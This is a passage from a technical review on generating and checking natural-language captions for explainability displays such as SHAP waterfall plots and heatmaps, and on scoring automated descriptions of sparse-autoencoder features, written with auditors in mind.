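The caption calls the visualisation "a local anomaly heatmap" and explains that it highlights areas that differ from a faultless board. The word "local" could help stop readers from generalising from one case, but only if they know the term. "This heatmap is about one board" would also work for readers who don't.

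The most useful part of the caption explains how to read the display, but the prompt's sample wording could have made it misleading. The sample equates blue with "not relevant", the same mistake people make when they take a missing highlight to mean irrelevance. GPT-5.6 Sol instead wrote that blue indicates little influence. It also added a warning that the map shows where and not why. The prompt has no instruction to state limits, so a different model, or the same model in another run, might have left the warning out.

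Under "in this instance", the caption places the bright area around a connector on the left of the board, which anyone can verify by looking. Its next suggestion, that the inspector check for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component, is sensible but comes from general knowledge of circuit boards. The caption then compares the heatmap to a visual pointer, which adds little for someone who has read this far.

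The prompt's instructions for writing the implication do not suit auditors. They call for a statement of how the display helps real users, and their examples are all benefits, such as fewer false positives. The prompt also calls for "any relevant accuracy improvements" from source studies, which is why the circuit-board caption ended with inspectors' results from earlier research, including a rise in defect detection from 82.0% to 93.0%. These results do not show whether the model is right about this board. Three of the seven captions in the study contained this kind of performance information, and in one of them it was unfavourable.

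A version of the prompt for auditors could drop the analogy and replace the implication with a part on what the display cannot show. It should also require a comparison with the baseline when the method has one. Truss and colleagues chose their prompt because its output was closest to expert-written explanations. They tested each caption as a whole, so their results cannot show which of the six parts helped readers.

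### What readers ask for

Readers given the choice would often pick the parts of a caption that are hardest to check. Feldhus and colleagues asked eight people with a background in computational linguistics to rate possible ingredients from 1 to 5. For the GPT-3.5 captions, summaries of the input scored 4.75 for usefulness. Associations or context, such as a remark that certain words are linked to positive emotions, scored 4.50. They rated numeric scores only 2.38. The template captions contained neither context nor numbers, and the same people wanted context added (4.00) much more than numbers (2.63).

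A caption that summarizes the input is pleasant to read, but it describes the review instead of the map. GPT-3.5 could have written that the reviewer enjoyed the film without seeing the scores. This suggests a test for captions, in which any sentence the writer could have produced without the display does not count as evidence about the model.

In a study by Martens and colleagues, 66 lay participants found GPT-4's stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, but some criticised them for mentioning too few attributes. Of 36 data scientists, five objected that the stories made assumptions, which one of them described as "postulating beyond the facts". Six others saw little added value because the stories mostly repeated the plot.

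One story shows what the five had in mind. It explains why a model predicted that a student would fail mathematics. It suggests that the student's poor health could be affecting their concentration, and it treats a journey to school of less than 15 minutes as a hint of effort to improve. The health rating and journey time are in the data, but nothing in the SHAP values supports either interpretation.

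The complaint about repetition came from people who could already read a SHAP plot. In *ContextualSHAP*, too, experts preferred succinct wording and saw only a marginal difference between text with context and generic text, while lay participants rated the text with context higher. A caption for a bank's model validators can probably skip explaining Shapley values, but it should still state the baseline and what the colours mean, since these vary between plots.

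### Description or story, short or complete

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that purely descriptive text often fails to convey an explanation, and recommends a story-like account of how the key features relate in context. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that fluent text may contain unsupported claims, lose its connection to the evidence and lead readers to mistake attribution for cause.

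The case for a story is reasonable for a customer who wants to understand a refusal, but much weaker for an auditor, who is looking for things that do not make sense. If the loan model lowered its output for people who apply on a Tuesday, a plain caption would state that this reduced the predicted chance of approval by 0.06, and an auditor would start asking questions. A language model told to write a plausible story would supply a reason, perhaps that people who apply on a working day are more likely to be unemployed, which would make the fault look like an insight into borrowers.

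Suggested reasons can still be useful as ideas for further tests. For example, an auditor could check whether the Tuesday effect disappears among applicants with jobs. These suggestions belong in a separate note labeled as guesses, so that nobody mistakes them for what the plot shows.

More complete captions can be less concise. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes Explingo, a system that uses one language model to write narratives from SHAP values and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives did particularly well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes less concise. In a study by Feldhus and colleagues, readers rated the templates 4.00 for being concise and quick to read, and GPT-3.5's captions only 2.38.

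People will also retain only a limited amount. In the line-chart experiment, participants reported an average of 2.28 takeaways from a single line with at most a short caption. A ten-sentence story about four features, each with its own reason, is probably more than they will retain. The caption can stay short if a table beside the plot lists the complete values, so that an auditor can look up anything the caption leaves out.

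### A model caption

Suppose that the loan model also uses other details about the applicant, whose effects are each smaller than 0.01 and cancel out. A caption for the waterfall plot, written for an auditor, could be:

> This plot breaks down the predicted chance of approval for one applicant. It starts at 0.60, the model's average output over all applicants, and ends at 0.56. Red bars show what raised the predicted chance, and blue bars show what lowered it. Low income lowered it by 0.17, and years in the same job raised it by 0.13. The plot omits the other details, which had effects smaller than 0.01. The income bar does not show how much a raise would change the prediction.

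Each sentence is there to prevent a particular mistake:

| Sentence | Misreading it should prevent |
|---|---|
| One applicant | Income always counts for more than years in the job |
| Start and end | 0.56 is above one half, so the applicant's details must have helped |
| Colours | Red is a warning sign |
| The two contributions | Years in the job cannot have mattered much |
| Omitted details | The model ignores everything without a bar |
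| Effect of a raise | Earning more would add 0.17 |

The caption doesn't explain why low income counted against the applicant, because the plot doesn't show why. It also leaves out the model's overall accuracy, which an auditor needs but should get from the validation report.

Some of the six sentences will be the same under every plot from this model. Only the final output and the sentence about the two contributions need new values for each applicant, and a template can insert them. An auditor reviewing 50 plots could read the fixed sentences once, at the top of the page, and then see just the applicant's numbers under each plot.

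## Generating captions and checking them against the display

The caption for the loan applicant's waterfall plot needs only a few new values for each plot, so a short program could write it. Many researchers instead use a language model, giving it either a table of the scores or an image of the plot. These methods make different mistakes, so how much checking a caption needs depends largely on the method.

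### Filled templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Feature] [raised/lowered] the predicted chance of approval by [size]." For the loan applicant, the program takes "income" from the table, picks "lowered" because the SHAP value is negative, and copies 0.17 as the size. It cannot add a feature that isn't in the table or reverse a single sign, which is why Feldhus and colleagues describe their template captions as faithful by design.

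A template can still make the same mistake in every caption. When a model has two possible outcomes, the SHAP values for one have the opposite sign from the values for the other. If the software exports values for "refused" and the template describes approval, every direction in every caption will be wrong. Anyone who compares one caption with its plot will see the mistake.

Templates take very little compute to run, but someone has to write and test the sentences, including those for awkward cases such as an effect that rounds to zero. The text is also monotonous. Readers in the study by Feldhus and colleagues rated their wish for more varied sentences at 4.25 out of 5, and the researchers doubt that templates alone will satisfy lay readers. An auditor who has to compare 50 applicants may prefer monotonous captions, because any difference between two of them reflects a difference between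 the plots.

### A language model with the scores

Feldhus and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the text of film reviews and news items with each word's score in brackets. Most of the errors it made when quoting the text in its captions were harmless, such as correcting typos and capital letters or changing "not reliable" to "unreliable". But in one caption it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the reviewer's opinion. A program that searches the review for each quoted phrase would catch this error, but it would also flag the harmless change to "unreliable".

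GPT-3.5 also made mistakes about the scores. It called some low-scoring words important and seems to have confused two meanings of "negative". In a map that explains the label "negative sentiment", a word with a negative score counts against that label. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its film-review captions, but in all of its captions for news items, where the labels are topics such as "Business".

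GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* has newer figures. In its experiment, five language models each used tables of SHAP values to caption 100 predictions. Each caption covered the four input features with the largest effects. The table shows how often the first drafts correctly stated a feature's rank, its sign and its value (the input itself, such as the applicant's income).

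| Model | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 92.0% | 99.3% |

Each model also checked its own captions, so some of these errors may come from the checking rather than the captions, and small differences between models mean little. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. Even at 98.0% accuracy, GPT-5 got 8 of 400 signs wrong, so as many as 8 captions in 100 could lead an auditor to think that something helped an applicant when it hurt them.

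Longer captions are less accurate. When the researchers started from drafts about eight features instead of four, the share of correct ranks fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which model did the checking. People make these mistakes too. In the experiments by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, members of the research team wrote 60 captions from similar tables and got about 95% of the ranks and 97% of the signs right.

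However, a language model tends to go wrong where the table contradicts common sense. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four models their reversed tables, 15% to 31% of the signs in the captions matched the original tables, depending on the model, compared with about 4% expected from ordinary slips. The models most often restored the original sign for students' past failures in class, which the reversed tables often presented as an advantage.

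The same thing happens with genuine tables. In one case from *An Agentic Approach*, a student's lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the caption described it as a disadvantage. An auditor most needs an accurate caption when a model has learned something odd, but that is also when the language model writing the caption is most likely to describe a more conventional pattern instead.

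The prompt can make this worse. Martens and colleagues told GPT-4 whether each prediction had been correct and asked for a plausible, fluent story about it. A captioning model that has been told a prediction was wrong can easily slant the story, and an auditor often doesn't know whether the prediction was correct. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text, uses a safer prompt that asks Llama 3.3 70B only to put the scores into words, not to explain the prediction itself.

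One of their examples shows why that instruction is hard to follow. A classifier misclassified the sentence "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". A large language model will probably understand the joke, and could caption the map by explaining it instead of reporting which words influenced the classifier. It is unknown whether models usually do this. The toolkit's 20 test users tried it before the captions were added, so their good ratings are not evidence about the captions.

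Captions take little time and compute to generate. In an experiment in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o took an average of 12 seconds and 575 tokens per text. Most of the work comes afterwards, because every caption can contain a different mistake and somebody has to check them all.

### A model that reads the picture

Sometimes an auditor has only a screenshot. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, must then work out from the image which label belongs to which bar, how long the bar is and what its colour means, all of which a table would have provided. Truss and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Nobody seems to have published error rates for current models that read SHAP plots or heatmaps from images, so the risk of misreading is hard to estimate.

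The closest evidence is old and concerns a mixture of methods. Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023) filled in a template with the help of a vision model in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*. Their program keeps the bright areas of a heatmap and treats each connected area as one object. It crops that part of the photograph and gives it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, to name the object. It then adds the object's position, size and main colours, and the parts of it where the heatmap is brightest.

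The naming step went wrong in two of the examples. One heatmap covered a go-kart and its driver, but the caption mentioned only a "car". Another covered two identical objects, and the caption called one a kite and the other a bird. Today's vision models recognise objects far better than CLIP did, but a reader who sees "car" still cannot tell whether the classifier or only the captioning model identified the object as a car.

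Tursun and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to assess the network from the captions. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they supplied a heatmap of the evidence for "tiger cat" and another for "bull mastiff". According to the captions, the first heatmap covered a dog and the second a cat. The rest of the prompt contradicted this by placing the "tiger cat" evidence on a cat. ChatGPT did not mention the contradiction and judged that the network could probably tell the two animals apart, since each heatmap was active on "the corresponding object". To get a reasonable answer for the go-kart and the kite, the researchers altered the captions before sending them.

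When a model writes a caption from an image of a waterfall plot, its numbers can be checked by addition, because the baseline plus the contributions must equal the final prediction. If the model misreads the loan applicant's income bar as −0.11, the total comes to 0.62 instead of the 0.56 shown at the end of the plot. This check can't detect two bars with swapped labels, since the total stays the same. Heatmaps offer no such check. It is therefore better to generate captions from the underlying scores when they are available, and to treat a caption made from an image alone as a draft for a person to compare with the image.

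### Scoring a caption against its table

Checking every caption against its table by hand is slow, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison. A second language model, the extractor, receives the caption but not the SHAP values. For each input feature the caption mentions, the extractor lists the rank, the sign and any value the caption gives. Ordinary code then compares this list with the table.

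Rank, sign and value each get a separate score. If *x* stands for one of the three, the formula is

$$\text{agreement}_x = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - n_\varnothing}$$

where *n* is the number of features in the caption and *n*<sub>∅</sub> is the number for which there was nothing to extract, usually because the caption quoted no value. The extracted entry for feature *j* is *x<sub>j</sub>*, and the entry in the table is *x<sub>j</sub>*\*. The function δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not.

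Suppose that a language model writes this about another loan applicant:

> Low income (€1,800) had the largest effect and lowered the chance of approval. Twelve years in the same job raised it. Debts of €6,000 lowered it, and modest savings lowered it slightly.

| Input feature | In the table | Extracted from the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Income | rank 1, lowered, €1,800 | rank 1, lowered, €1,800 |
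| Debts | rank 2, lowered, €9,000 | rank 3, lowered, €6,000 |
| Years in the job | rank 3, raised, 12 | rank 2, raised, 12 |
| Savings | rank 4, raised, €2,500 | rank 4, lowered, no value |

The caption swaps the ranks of debts and years in the job, so two of the four ranks are right and rank agreement is 50%. A single swap always makes two ranks wrong, so this score makes the caption look worse than it is. The caption gives savings the wrong sign, so three of the four signs are right and sign agreement is 75%. It quotes three values and gets the one for debts wrong, so value agreement is 67%.

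*An Agentic Approach* counts a missing value as correct and would give the same caption 75% for values. Under that rule, a caption with no numbers scores 100%, so value scores from the two studies are not comparable.

The formula has other gaps. It counts only the features that the extractor finds, so a caption that mentioned only income could score 100% on every measure. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also exclude any feature that a caption mentions but the model never used. Neither score covers the SHAP values, so a caption could report the effect of income as −0.71 instead of −0.17 without lowering either score. A few lines of code can close these gaps by comparing the two lists of features and looking up every quoted contribution.

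Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the check with GPT-4o as the extractor. It flagged all 60 captions that they had generated from scrambled tables and 8 of the 60 captions written by people. Seven of those eight contained a real mistake or an ambiguity, so one was a false alarm.

These are good results, but a caption generated from a scrambled table has at least two wrong ranks, and one with a single wrong sign may be easier to miss. Sixty successes out of 60 are also compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

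Vague wording causes most of the disagreements that remain. One caption in *An Agentic Approach* said that possession "slightly" improved a football team's chances and that attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost. The features were in the right order, but the extractors differed on which effect was larger. Another caption correctly put a student's past failures last but introduced them with "most critically". If a language model cannot work out the order, an auditor may not either, so such a false alarm is still a reason to rewrite the sentence.

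Comparing a caption with a human-written one is a poor substitute for extraction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of generated and human-written captions. Reversing all the ranks and signs in the source table made the generated captions wrong, but they still mentioned the same features in much the same words, and the similarity fell by at most about 0.01 from about 0.93.

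### Reasons that the table cannot confirm

A caption can pass all these checks and still mislead. For example, it might give the correct rank, sign and value for income, then add "because people on low incomes miss more repayments", a reason that can't be checked against anything in the table.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had the extractor list such reasons separately and tried to score them by perplexity. If a language model gives the *N* tokens of a sentence the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, then

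$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

The method works under ideal conditions. When the researchers rewrote 47 reasons from captions to sound unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But the method failed on the reasons that language models had written for the reversed tables. A person can make a sensible sentence unreasonable by negating it, whereas a language model asked to defend a strange claim words the defense as naturally as possible. *An Agentic Approach* repeated the test in a pilot experiment, got uninformative results and dropped it.

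Perplexity has a deeper problem for auditors, because it measures how ordinary a sentence is rather than whether it is accurate. "People who apply on a Tuesday are less likely to be approved" would have high perplexity but could accurately describe a faulty model. The usual explanation about low incomes could have nothing to do with the model's calculation, yet its perplexity would be low. A high score is therefore at most a reason to recheck a sentence, and a low score does not justify keeping it.

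### Loops that correct their own captions

A check that identifies the faulty feature can also help repair the caption. *An Agentic Approach* uses such a check in a loop of language-model agents. One agent writes the caption, and a second extracts its claims and reports any errors, such as a wrong sign for savings. The first agent then revises the caption, and the check runs again. Some versions add a critic, which also supplies the correct entry from the table, and a coherence agent, which suggests ways to improve the flow.

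The researchers tested the loop on 100 drafts by an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one error in 30 of the drafts. With the simplest version of the loop, this number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

Claude could correct the captions from a bare report because the table was in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed more help, and ended with 14 faulty captions in the simple version and 5 with a critic. Most models improved little further with up to ten rounds, and nearly all the errors still reported at the end were the extractor's mistakes.

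The coherence agent did harm. With Claude, it left 28 captions with errors, hardly fewer than at the start, and rank agreement fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. In a caption about a credit applicant, the agent suggested moving the sentence about other instalment plans because it interrupted a list of points in the applicant's favour. The move would have made the text smoother but put the feature in the wrong place. Any instruction to improve style should therefore come before the last check.

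A vote among five extractors reduced the extraction mistakes but did not eliminate them. With the vote in place and Claude as the writer, the simple loop left only one faulty caption. But in 14 of the 18 extraction mistakes that remained, at least one model had been right and was outvoted. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best extractor of the five, the vote made several versions of the loop worse.

The fall from 30 to 3 needs some caution because, in these runs, the same model, Claude, wrote the captions, checked them and supplied the final count. The researchers read the captions that still had reported errors, but they deliberately left out of the study any faulty captions that the check had passed. Three is therefore the number of captions that Claude still marked as wrong. The revisions also steer the captions toward wording that the extractor can read. This is sometimes useful, as when Claude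 added "second most impactful factor" to a sentence that had only a vague "slightly", but it does not prove that a different reader would find the captions correct.

A loop may not be worth running for the plain captions that suit auditors. Each round needs at least one more extraction and one more rewrite, and a vote needs five extractions. Most of that work goes into restoring ranks, signs and values that a template would have copied correctly the first time.

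### Fluent text that owes little to the display

Extraction tests a caption's claims one by one. Many studies instead use ratings of the whole text, but Lukassen and colleagues found that these ratings hardly depend on whether the writer had a display to describe.

In one study, researchers trained four models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and had three language models explain the forecasts for three weeks. Some prompts included SHAP values. Others included scores from LIME, which fits a simple model to the forecasting model's predictions around one case and uses the simple model's weights as attributions. The rest contained no attributions, only the forecast, the inputs and accuracy figures. Using eight prompt styles, the researchers generated 660 explanations, which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

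| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in that rating. The choice of language model accounted for up to 50%. More elaborate prompting also made little difference. Having the model write several drafts and merge them raised the average rating from 4.35 to 4.44, but used about seven times as many tokens as a direct request.

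The SHAP values may still have been useful despite this result. A language model already knows that people use more electricity in winter and change their habits on holidays, so it can write a sensible account of a forecast from the inputs alone. The accuracy rating measured whether a text agreed with the information in its prompt, and a text written without attributions could not misreport them. A reader's judgment that a text is accurate and helpful is therefore almost no evidence that it describes the display. Electricity use is unusually easy to guess about, and the effect may be smaller where common knowledge helps less.

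An auditor can adapt the experiment to test a captioning system. Martens and colleagues use the term LLMstories for texts that a language model writes from the inputs and the prediction, without any SHAP values. The auditor can generate a few of these and compare them with the real captions. Sentences that appear in both were probably not based on the plot. The auditor can also reverse the signs in the table and generate the caption again. Any statement about direction that stays the same did not come from the table.

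### Language models as judges

The ratings in that experiment also have a weakness, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the texts and was one of the two judges. Its texts received the highest average rating, 4.66, compared with 4.29 for GPT-4o's. They may well have been better, but language models tend to favour their own writing, and averaging over two judges reduces that bias without removing it.

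*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a newer judge. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, for eight qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. The model took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. The researchers also asked 48 people to rate a few of the explanations.

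For the text-only explanations, the average ratings by people and by GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.693. That is a strong association, but it pools ratings of four explanations on eight qualities, so part of it may come from people and GPT-5.4 agreeing that explanations are generally clearer than they are useful. Correlations within single qualities were erratic. The correlation was 0.389 for clarity but −0.894 for how far an explanation helps someone act, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from people. Each of these two figures is based on only four explanations, so both could easily change in a larger study.

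For auditors, the ratings of faithfulness matter most. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with a test on the models themselves, which removes input features in order of their supposed importance and measures how much the output changes. The output should change a lot if an explanation has identified the important features. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with this test, but up to 0.749 with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly. The researchers point out that the stronger correlation may partly reflect SHAP being generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

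The judge's prompt also included the name of the method and the type of model. The judge rated explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood model, as the most transparent, so its ratings may have reflected the reputations of the methods and models as much as the quality of the explanations. Even a skilled judge cannot observe what the model computes if it has only the text and the display.

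A language model can usefully point out jargon or confusing sentences in a caption. Extraction and ordinary code should be used to check the caption against the table, and checking whether the table matches the model being studied requires experiments on that model.

### Accepting a batch of captions

Suppose that a bank has generated 1,000 captions for its loan model and an auditor has to decide whether to use them. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

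1. Keep the table behind every plot, with its baseline, its output and the outcome to which the values refer. Check one caption by hand to make sure that the signs belong to that outcome.
2. Fill in names, directions and numbers with a template. If a language model rephrases the result, record its version and its prompt, and finish all changes of style before the next step.
3. Use ordinary code to check that the caption names the right features and no others, that every number matches the table after rounding, and that every quoted word occurs in the input.
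4. Have a different language model extract the rank and sign of each feature. Reject any caption with a mismatch, however good the average for the batch, and rewrite any sentence that the extractor cannot interpret.
5. Remove every sentence that has no basis in the table or in the documentation of the method.
6. Test the checks by planting captions with one error each. Include some in which a strange but correct sign has become a sensible wrong one, since language models are prone to this mistake.
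7. Have a person compare a random sample of the accepted captions with their plots. If *n* captions contain no error, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so a clean sample of 60 rules out rates above 5%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%.
8. Look separately at the captions for the most surprising plots, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

If a reviewer finds a wrong caption at either of the last two steps, the bank has to find out how the error passed the earlier checks, regenerate the whole batch and draw a new sample.

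## Writing and scoring descriptions of learned features

A bank can check the captions for its loan model against a table of SHAP values, but no such table exists for a learned feature. The person or model describing the feature has to guess its meaning from examples and then test the guess on new inputs.

### From examples to a description

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method for writing and scoring descriptions in 2023. They developed it for single neurons, and researchers now use it for SAE features too. A program runs a large collection of texts through the model and records which ones activate the feature. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of these texts with the activating words marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which new texts will activate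 the feature.

An explainer that reads only the texts that activate a feature most strongly may describe a special case of what the feature responds to. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore divided each feature's activating texts into four groups by activation strength and took five from each.

Explainers sometimes write descriptions for features that have no coherent pattern. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern in the top activating texts for 155 of them. Neuronpedia's descriptions were accurate for 23 of the other 45. An auditor who opened a random dashboard from this SAE would therefore have about a one in nine chance of finding a coherent pattern with an accurate description. This figure is for one layer of one model, and other SAEs may do much better.

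Some newer systems describe features without using example texts. Meng and colleagues add the feature's direction to a language model's internal activity and train the model to describe it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do the same, but also train the model on how well its descriptions work. The model writes six candidate descriptions of each feature, and another model writes four short texts to fit each description. Further training favours descriptions whose texts strongly activate the feature.

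In one example from He and colleagues, GPT-5 described a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A text written to fit this description did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer described the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with three such titles activated it about four times as strongly as any text in Neuronpedia's records.

### Simulation and detection scores

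In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the actual activation on token *i*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. For the feature described in the first section as "apologies for late payment", the actual activations on the four words "Sorry about late rent" might be 9, 0, 0 and 3, and the simulated ones 8, 0, 2 and 2. The correlation is then 0.95. It would be the same if every simulated value were half as large, so the score measures how well a description predicts the pattern of activation but not its strength.

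In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to images. They cut each image into 16 squares, had a model caption every square, and asked the scorer to predict the activations from the captions. When they shuffled the captions as a check, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero.

Detection scoring takes less compute because the scorer gives only one yes-or-no answer per text, judging whether the description implies that the text will activate the feature. In DECODE, Kim and colleagues also use a variant called fuzzing, in which the scorer reads an activating text with some words marked and decides whether those are the active words. A description that scores high on detection but low on fuzzing has probably captured the topic but not the specific words that activate the feature.

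Suppose that a scorer applies "apologies for late payment" to ten new texts, of which five activate the feature. It accepts four of those five but misses "My bad, rent's coming Friday". It rejects four of the other five but wrongly accepts "We are sorry that your refund is late". Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\right) = 80\%$$

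With only five texts of each kind, a result of four out of five (80%) is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. That range includes the 50% that guessing would give on average.

A bigger test would narrow that range, but its mix of texts would still be unrealistic. Half of the test texts activate the feature, whereas in ordinary use perhaps one text in 1,000 does. If the two success rates stayed the same across 100,000 texts, the scorer would accept 80 of the 100 activating texts and 19,980 of the 99,900 others. Only 0.4% of the texts it accepted would activate the feature.

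The score also depends on which non-activating texts the test includes. They are often random, as in DECODE, and most random texts contain no apology. If the test has no near misses, such as apologies for other things, the description "apologies" would score about as well as the longer one.

### Inputs that a feature misses

Some texts fit a feature's description but do not activate the feature. Detection tests rarely expose this problem because their examples are either texts that activate the feature or random texts, few of which fit the description.

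*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* looks directly for texts that a feature misses. For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The researchers left descriptions out of the prompt so that a poor description could not cause a miss. In early trials, adding a description had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

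Of 1,347 features with an automated description score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. The eight features mentioned in the first section responded to none of them.

The new texts were mostly good imitations. In a blind check, human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

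Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the researchers had filtered out rare features and many that need a long context. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they drew passed the filters. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may care most about rare features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000.

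**Absorption** is one known cause of such gaps. Training rewards an SAE for keeping feature activity low. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. If the algebra feature also encodes that a text is mathematical, the mathematics feature can stay inactive on algebra texts, which reduces total activity. The description "mathematics" still fits every text that activates the mathematics feature, but the feature no longer activates on algebra.

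Kim and colleagues report a similar case from an expert using DECODE. One feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each looked sensible alone, but the expert noticed only by comparing them that the first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

An inactive feature is weak evidence that what its description names is absent. If a feature described as "harmful requests" stays inactive throughout a conversation, the user may still have made a harmful request that activated a more specific feature instead.

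### One description for many features

The opposite problem arises when several features share a description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed short descriptions that experts had written for 722 features of two language models. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The description "Plural nouns" was used for 101 features across 18 layers.

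McCann also expresses the overlap in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 722 features takes log<sub>2</sub> 722, or about 9.5 bits. The descriptions provide 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone reading a single dashboard, which already names the model and layer. Many of the 722 features also concern the same subject, singular and plural forms. On the other hand, the count treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different descriptions, although a reader could hardly tell them apart.

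Machine-written descriptions within a single layer also provide some evidence. He and colleagues compared 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B in pairs. They took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also in the 10% with the most similar descriptions. That share would be 10% if directions and wording were unrelated. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The default descriptions were often broad, such as "technical terms related to web development and design".

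A detection score cannot reveal this overlap, because it measures one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature *f* with the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with its own:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\bigl[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\bigr]$$

For each neighbour *g*, the text *t*<sup>+</sup> activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*<sup>−</sup> activates *g* but not *f*. *J* is the probability a language model gives, when shown *f*'s description, that a text activates *f*. In the "sta" example, the description "words beginning with 'sta'" fits "station" and "state" equally well, so the score against that neighbour would be about 0.5. Adding "except 'state'" should bring it close to 1. The score could therefore expose some cases of absorption too, but McCann has not tested this.

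The same paper also suggests a method that takes less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same description. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. But an explainer could avoid the penalty by changing a word, so the discrimination score is better. A simple fix is to keep the experts' optional notes, which included details such as "algebra contexts" that the short descriptions omitted.

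### Effects on the model's output

Activating texts show what turns a feature on, but an auditor may also want to know what the feature makes the model do. In the data McCann analysed, some descriptions concern the input, such as "plural nouns", and others the output, such as "promotes plural verbs". Both kinds could apply to the same feature, and an explainer given only activating texts may miss the effect on the output.

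Researchers can test a description of a feature's effect on output by steering, which means increasing the feature's activity while the model writes. In one study, researchers gave models openings such as "I think" and collected three sets of continuations, one with the described feature amplified and two with other, randomly chosen features amplified. A language model then chose the set that best matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

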